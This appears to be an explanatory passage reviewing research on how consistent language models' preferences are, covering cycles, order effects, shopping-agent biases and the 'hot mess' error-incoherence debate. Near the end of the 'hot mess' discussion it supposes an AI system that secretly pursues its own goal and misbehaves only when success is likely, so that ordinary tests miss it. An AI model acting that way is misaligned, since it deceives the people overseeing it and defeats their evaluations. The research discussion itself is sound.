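| Kev-4B | Separately | Less than 51–49 | 74.7% | 57.8% |
| Jev | Together | 55–45 to 63–37 | 72.9% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | Together | 67–33 to 75–25 | 54.9% | 49.7% |

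Kev-4B was the most consistent and did slightly better than Jev with two options, but worse with a long list. Qwen was the least consistent and the least accurate. These models differ in other ways too, but the results don't suggest that inconsistency is useful in itself. Inconsistency helps only if the other options give the model useful information.

### Do language models have a ranking?

Jev and the gambling learner have tasks with correct answers. When researchers ask a language model whether it would rather have a kayak or a horse, they can't mark the answer right or wrong, so they can only check whether its answers are consistent with each other.

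Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They usually asked each question ten times with the outcomes in each order, then looked for utilities that would explain the answers.

Larger models were more consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% we would expect if every preference were random. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to the average utility of their outcomes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

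This is the best evidence that language models become more coherent as they become more capable. But the test of transitivity is fairly easy, because many of the 500 outcomes are so different that almost any chooser would rank them the same way. Cycles are more likely among options that are close in value.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, used harder choices, asking five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations were grouped into six sets by severity, each containing seven kinds, such as disloyalty and physical harm. The researchers presented every pair within a set in both orders and analysed each order separately, which gave 12 sets of choices per model. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model's output, so they didn't have to repeat the questions.

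| Test | Sets that passed, all five models | Sets that passed, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The preferences contain no cycle | 36 of 60 | 10 of 12 |
| The model follows one ranking at least 90% of the time for every pair | 8 of 60 | 6 of 12 |
| Some mixture of transitive rankings fits the choices | 13 of 60 | 5 of 12 |

A set can pass the first test and fail the third. Suppose a model picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 55% of the time. The majority choices form no cycle, but the rates for A over B, B over C and C over A (90%, 90% and 45%) add up to 225%, above the 200% limit for any mixture of transitive rankings.

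Failing 24 of 60 sets is closer than it looks to having cycles in fewer than 1% of triples, because a set of seven options contains 35 triples and a single cycle is enough to fail the set. If 1% of triples were cycles, up to 35% of sets could fail. If the models had chosen at random within each pair, only about one set in 400 would have passed.

Presentation order had a more worrying effect. Reversing the order within each pair changed the model's ranking or its pattern of violations in 26 of 30 cases. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, but its results still changed in three of six cases. One of Grok's rankings almost reversed, which could happen if Grok had no real preference and mostly picked whichever violation came first.

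### What averaging hides

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over severity and order, four of the five models had a transitive ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking didn't match the ranking in any individual set. The researchers conclude that averaging can create an order that doesn't exist in the individual sets.

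Mazeika and colleagues deliberately averaged models' answers over the order of the two options. They argue that a model may always answer "A" because it is indifferent and must pick one. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever was listed first, but it always took the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Averaging also made the fitted utilities better at predicting the models' other choices.

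The example supports their view that GPT-4o has *some* preferences, but it doesn't prove indifference. Adding a single dollar to one option would sway an indifferent chooser, so if GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders at $2,500 and at $4,000, its preferences would be incomplete. Whether its preferences are indifferent or incomplete, whoever orders the options can decide which one it picks.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, object to fitting a single set of utilities. They tested seven open-weight models on four kinds of comparison: which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities was bigger, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life.

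In the car dilemma, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Nearly all the models violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than a single ranking with independent noise would allow. The violations remained when the researchers analyzed each combination of wording and order separately.

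Hard-to-compare pairs could explain a failure to meet the strong standard, as with the frogs' calls, but not a cycle like GPT-OSS 20B's. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several transitive rankings, perhaps because it learned from text by people with different values, and that it uses one ranking at a time to answer. Using their method on the car dilemma, they found the equivalent of about 4.9 rankings in DeepSeek-R1 14B, 2.6 in a sample of people and one in Gemma 4 31B.

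Different values can't be the whole explanation, because some models also needed three to five rankings for the sizes of cities. They may have had several ways of guessing. In Wasson and colleagues' tests of other models, most sets didn't fit any mixture of rankings.

Newer models aren't always more consistent. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested models as judges of the quality of long answers. It found cycles in 4.7% of the testable judgements by GPT-4o, the oldest of the three models, compared with 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

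### Useful information, human habits and wording

A model that changes its choice when the prompt changes may be responding to new information, like the diner who orders steak after hearing about the frog's legs. Studies of AI shopping agents often do not separate these cases from real inconsistency.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports more than 80,000 trials in which 17 models chose products. For 14 of the models, a higher rating raised a product's chance of selection by 30 to 80 percentage points. The increase for GPT-4o Mini was about 20 points, which was still more than four times the increase for people. A strong response to ratings isn't inconsistent, because ratings are evidence of quality. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1 Nano were clearer failures of consistency, because they were so sensitive to the order of the products that ratings had little effect on their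 choices.

In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), models chose between a well-known brand and a fictional one with identical specifications. They strongly favoured the well-known brand until the researchers added advertising copy to the fictional one. Claims about clinical trials or satisfied customers overcame the preference 50% to 73% of the time. Sales pressure, such as a warning that stocks were low, did so only 9.6% to 12.9% of the time. The models were therefore fairly good at ignoring sales pressure, but they often believed claims they couldn't check. This makes them more like the forager that a trader deceives by hiding C than like the coffee drinker with cyclic preferences.

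Some changes in choice look like habits copied from people. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models chose premium products about 3.5 times as often for a special treat as for a normal purchase, which is reasonable because the buyer has said what the purchase is for. But they also chose premium products 36% more often when the buyer was paying with a gift card instead of a checking account, even though the source of the money doesn't affect how good the product is. People do the same thing, and models learn from what people write.

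*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tested for imitation more directly by offering ChatGPT and Qwen a choice between a safe option and a risky one. The models' choices depended on whether the safe option was in a currency that people tend to prefer. The currency affected their choices about as much as the safe option's value did, with effect sizes of 0.61 and 0.56. The gambling learner responded to decoys because its calculations were noisy, so removing the noise should remove the response, but a habit copied from text wouldn't necessarily go away when a model got better at arithmetic.

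Other changes seem to come from neither information nor human habits. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) examined how much money models would accept for an inconvenience to the user, such as lost time. Writing the prompt in a language other than English almost always raised the amount, sometimes about a hundredfold. Differences in the cost of living didn't clearly explain the pattern.

Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-4o's utilities were closely correlated across seven languages. Both results can be right, because a correlation measures whether the model gives high utilities to the same outcomes in each language. A model could prefer more money and shorter waits in every language, but still put very different prices on an hour of waiting depending on the language.

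In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), the models were also coherent about the economic content of their investments, but their portfolio choices sometimes depended on irrelevant features of the menu.

### Other meanings of "incoherent"

Some AI researchers use "incoherent" for something that has nothing to do with utility functions. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that fears about AI pursuing the wrong goal assume that a superintelligent system would be "supercoherent", whereas people are intelligent and yet a "hot mess" of conflicting behaviour. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this idea into a measurement. They divided a model's errors into two parts:

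error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ when it tries the same task repeatedly. The researchers define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error.

Suppose one model always overestimates a distance by 10 km. Its mean squared error is 100 km², all from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0%. Another model is right on average, but its guesses have a standard deviation of 1 km. Its mean squared error is only 1 km², but its error-incoherence is 100% because all of that error comes from variance.

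This measure is independent of whether an agent's preferences fit a utility function.

| Agent | Does a fixed utility function fit its choices? | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| A robot that always opens empty boxes instead of picking up coins | Yes | 0% |
| A chooser that always takes A over B, B over C and C over A, when the right ranking is A, B, C | No | 0% |
| A chooser that follows the right ranking, apart from rare random slips | Yes, apart from the slips | Close to 100% |

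Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, use "coherent" in a third sense, to describe an agent that seems to be working toward a goal. They ask whether a policy looks more like the solution to a randomly chosen goal or like a policy picked at random. If a classifier puts the probability that it is a solution to a goal at 80%, the policy's score is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. In small artificial worlds where an agent could always stay put, policies with high scores tended to keep moving and to reach more places. This behavior is closer to what people fear from power-seeking AI than a lack of cycles is. However, their test on a real language model only distinguished between two ways of training it, which is far from detecting a hidden goal.

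### Does size reduce random error?

Hägele and colleagues tested several models, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually ran each task at least 30 times.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors from both bias and variance. As the models got larger, the share of error due to variance fell on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was random. Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failure will more often look like an industrial accident than like the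 pursuit of a wrong goal.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that an almost perfect model could have very high error-incoherence and still be just as able to pursue a dangerous goal. It also disputes the trend with model size, since on four of five groups of questions, error-incoherence fell as the Gemma 3 models got larger.

In the comments on the critique, the researchers conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that parts of their blog post were sloppy, but they defended the main findings. One of them argued that developers are working to reduce the total number of errors, and that the paper is about what the remaining errors will look like. If an AI system secretly pursued its own goal, its errors would show up as bias, because it would keep aiming at the same wrong outcome.

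That is true if the tests include situations where the system would act on its goal. A system that misbehaved only when it had a good chance of succeeding would add almost nothing to its bias on exam questions. The share of error due to variance can also rise while both kinds of error fall. If bias² falls from 4 to 1 and variance from 4 to 3, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 75%.

### Longer reasoning

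The paper's most consistent finding is that error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were much more variable, though about equally accurate.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that this may reflect the questions rather than the models. A short argument may support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one could support any of them. Models may also reason for longer when they are already unsure.

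A better test is to change how much reasoning a model does. With larger reasoning budgets, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning therefore seems to be more a sign of uncertainty than a cause of random error. Averaging several attempts also reduced error-incoherence, because it lowers variance without affecting bias. For example, if bias² and variance are equal, averaging four attempts cuts error-incoherence from 50% to 20%. But an agent can't average actions it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

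Reasoning also appears to make models more coherent in the usual sense. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested several families of models on the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-4B switched sharply from a sure amount to a gamble once the gamble's average payoff was higher.

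But when the researchers told the same model to act afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. It often reasoned that the gamble was better but that the user wanted it to show fear. The instruction lowered its compliance with the axioms only modestly, so a model can be quite consistent within one prompt and choose very differently under another.

Reasoning may help less when models can't calculate the answer, as they can with a gamble's average payoff. There is no such calculation for the price of an hour's delay, and in *Cash or Comfort?*, asking models to reason step by step made the boundary between the payments they accepted and refused noisier. Wasson and colleagues tested all five models without reasoning. If GPT-5.2 had reasoned first, it might have ranked the moral violations more consistently, or it might have found good arguments on both sides.

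### The tests that are missing

Wasson and colleagues mention money pumps but didn't try to run one. Their results, like those of Mazeika and colleagues, come from questions asked separately, so the models' earlier choices couldn't affect later ones. An agent that remembers its past trades could have the same cyclic preferences and still avoid losing money to a pump, for example by following Thornley's policy of never taking an option worse than one it has turned down.

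A direct test would first find a preference cycle in a model's separate answers, then give the model some money and offer it paid swaps around that cycle. In half the trials, the model would see a record of its earlier trades. If it lost money only without the record, remembering its trades would be protecting it. If it lost money either way, a trader could exploit it even when it had the record.

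Researchers could also test how training methods affect consistency. Developers often train language models with a single reward function fitted to people's judgements of pairs of answers. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), some newer methods drop the assumption that these judgements are transitive and instead look for a policy that no rival can beat in more than half of comparisons.

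Suppose the judges are Alice, Bob and Carol, whose majority votes form a cycle among plans X, Y and Z. If all three plans are available, the best policy under such a method picks each a third of the time. If only two are available, it picks the majority's favourite, so its choices form the same cycle. Stronger optimization would then make the model's choices match the cycle more closely. The survey found no study that checked whether models trained by these methods choose consistently.
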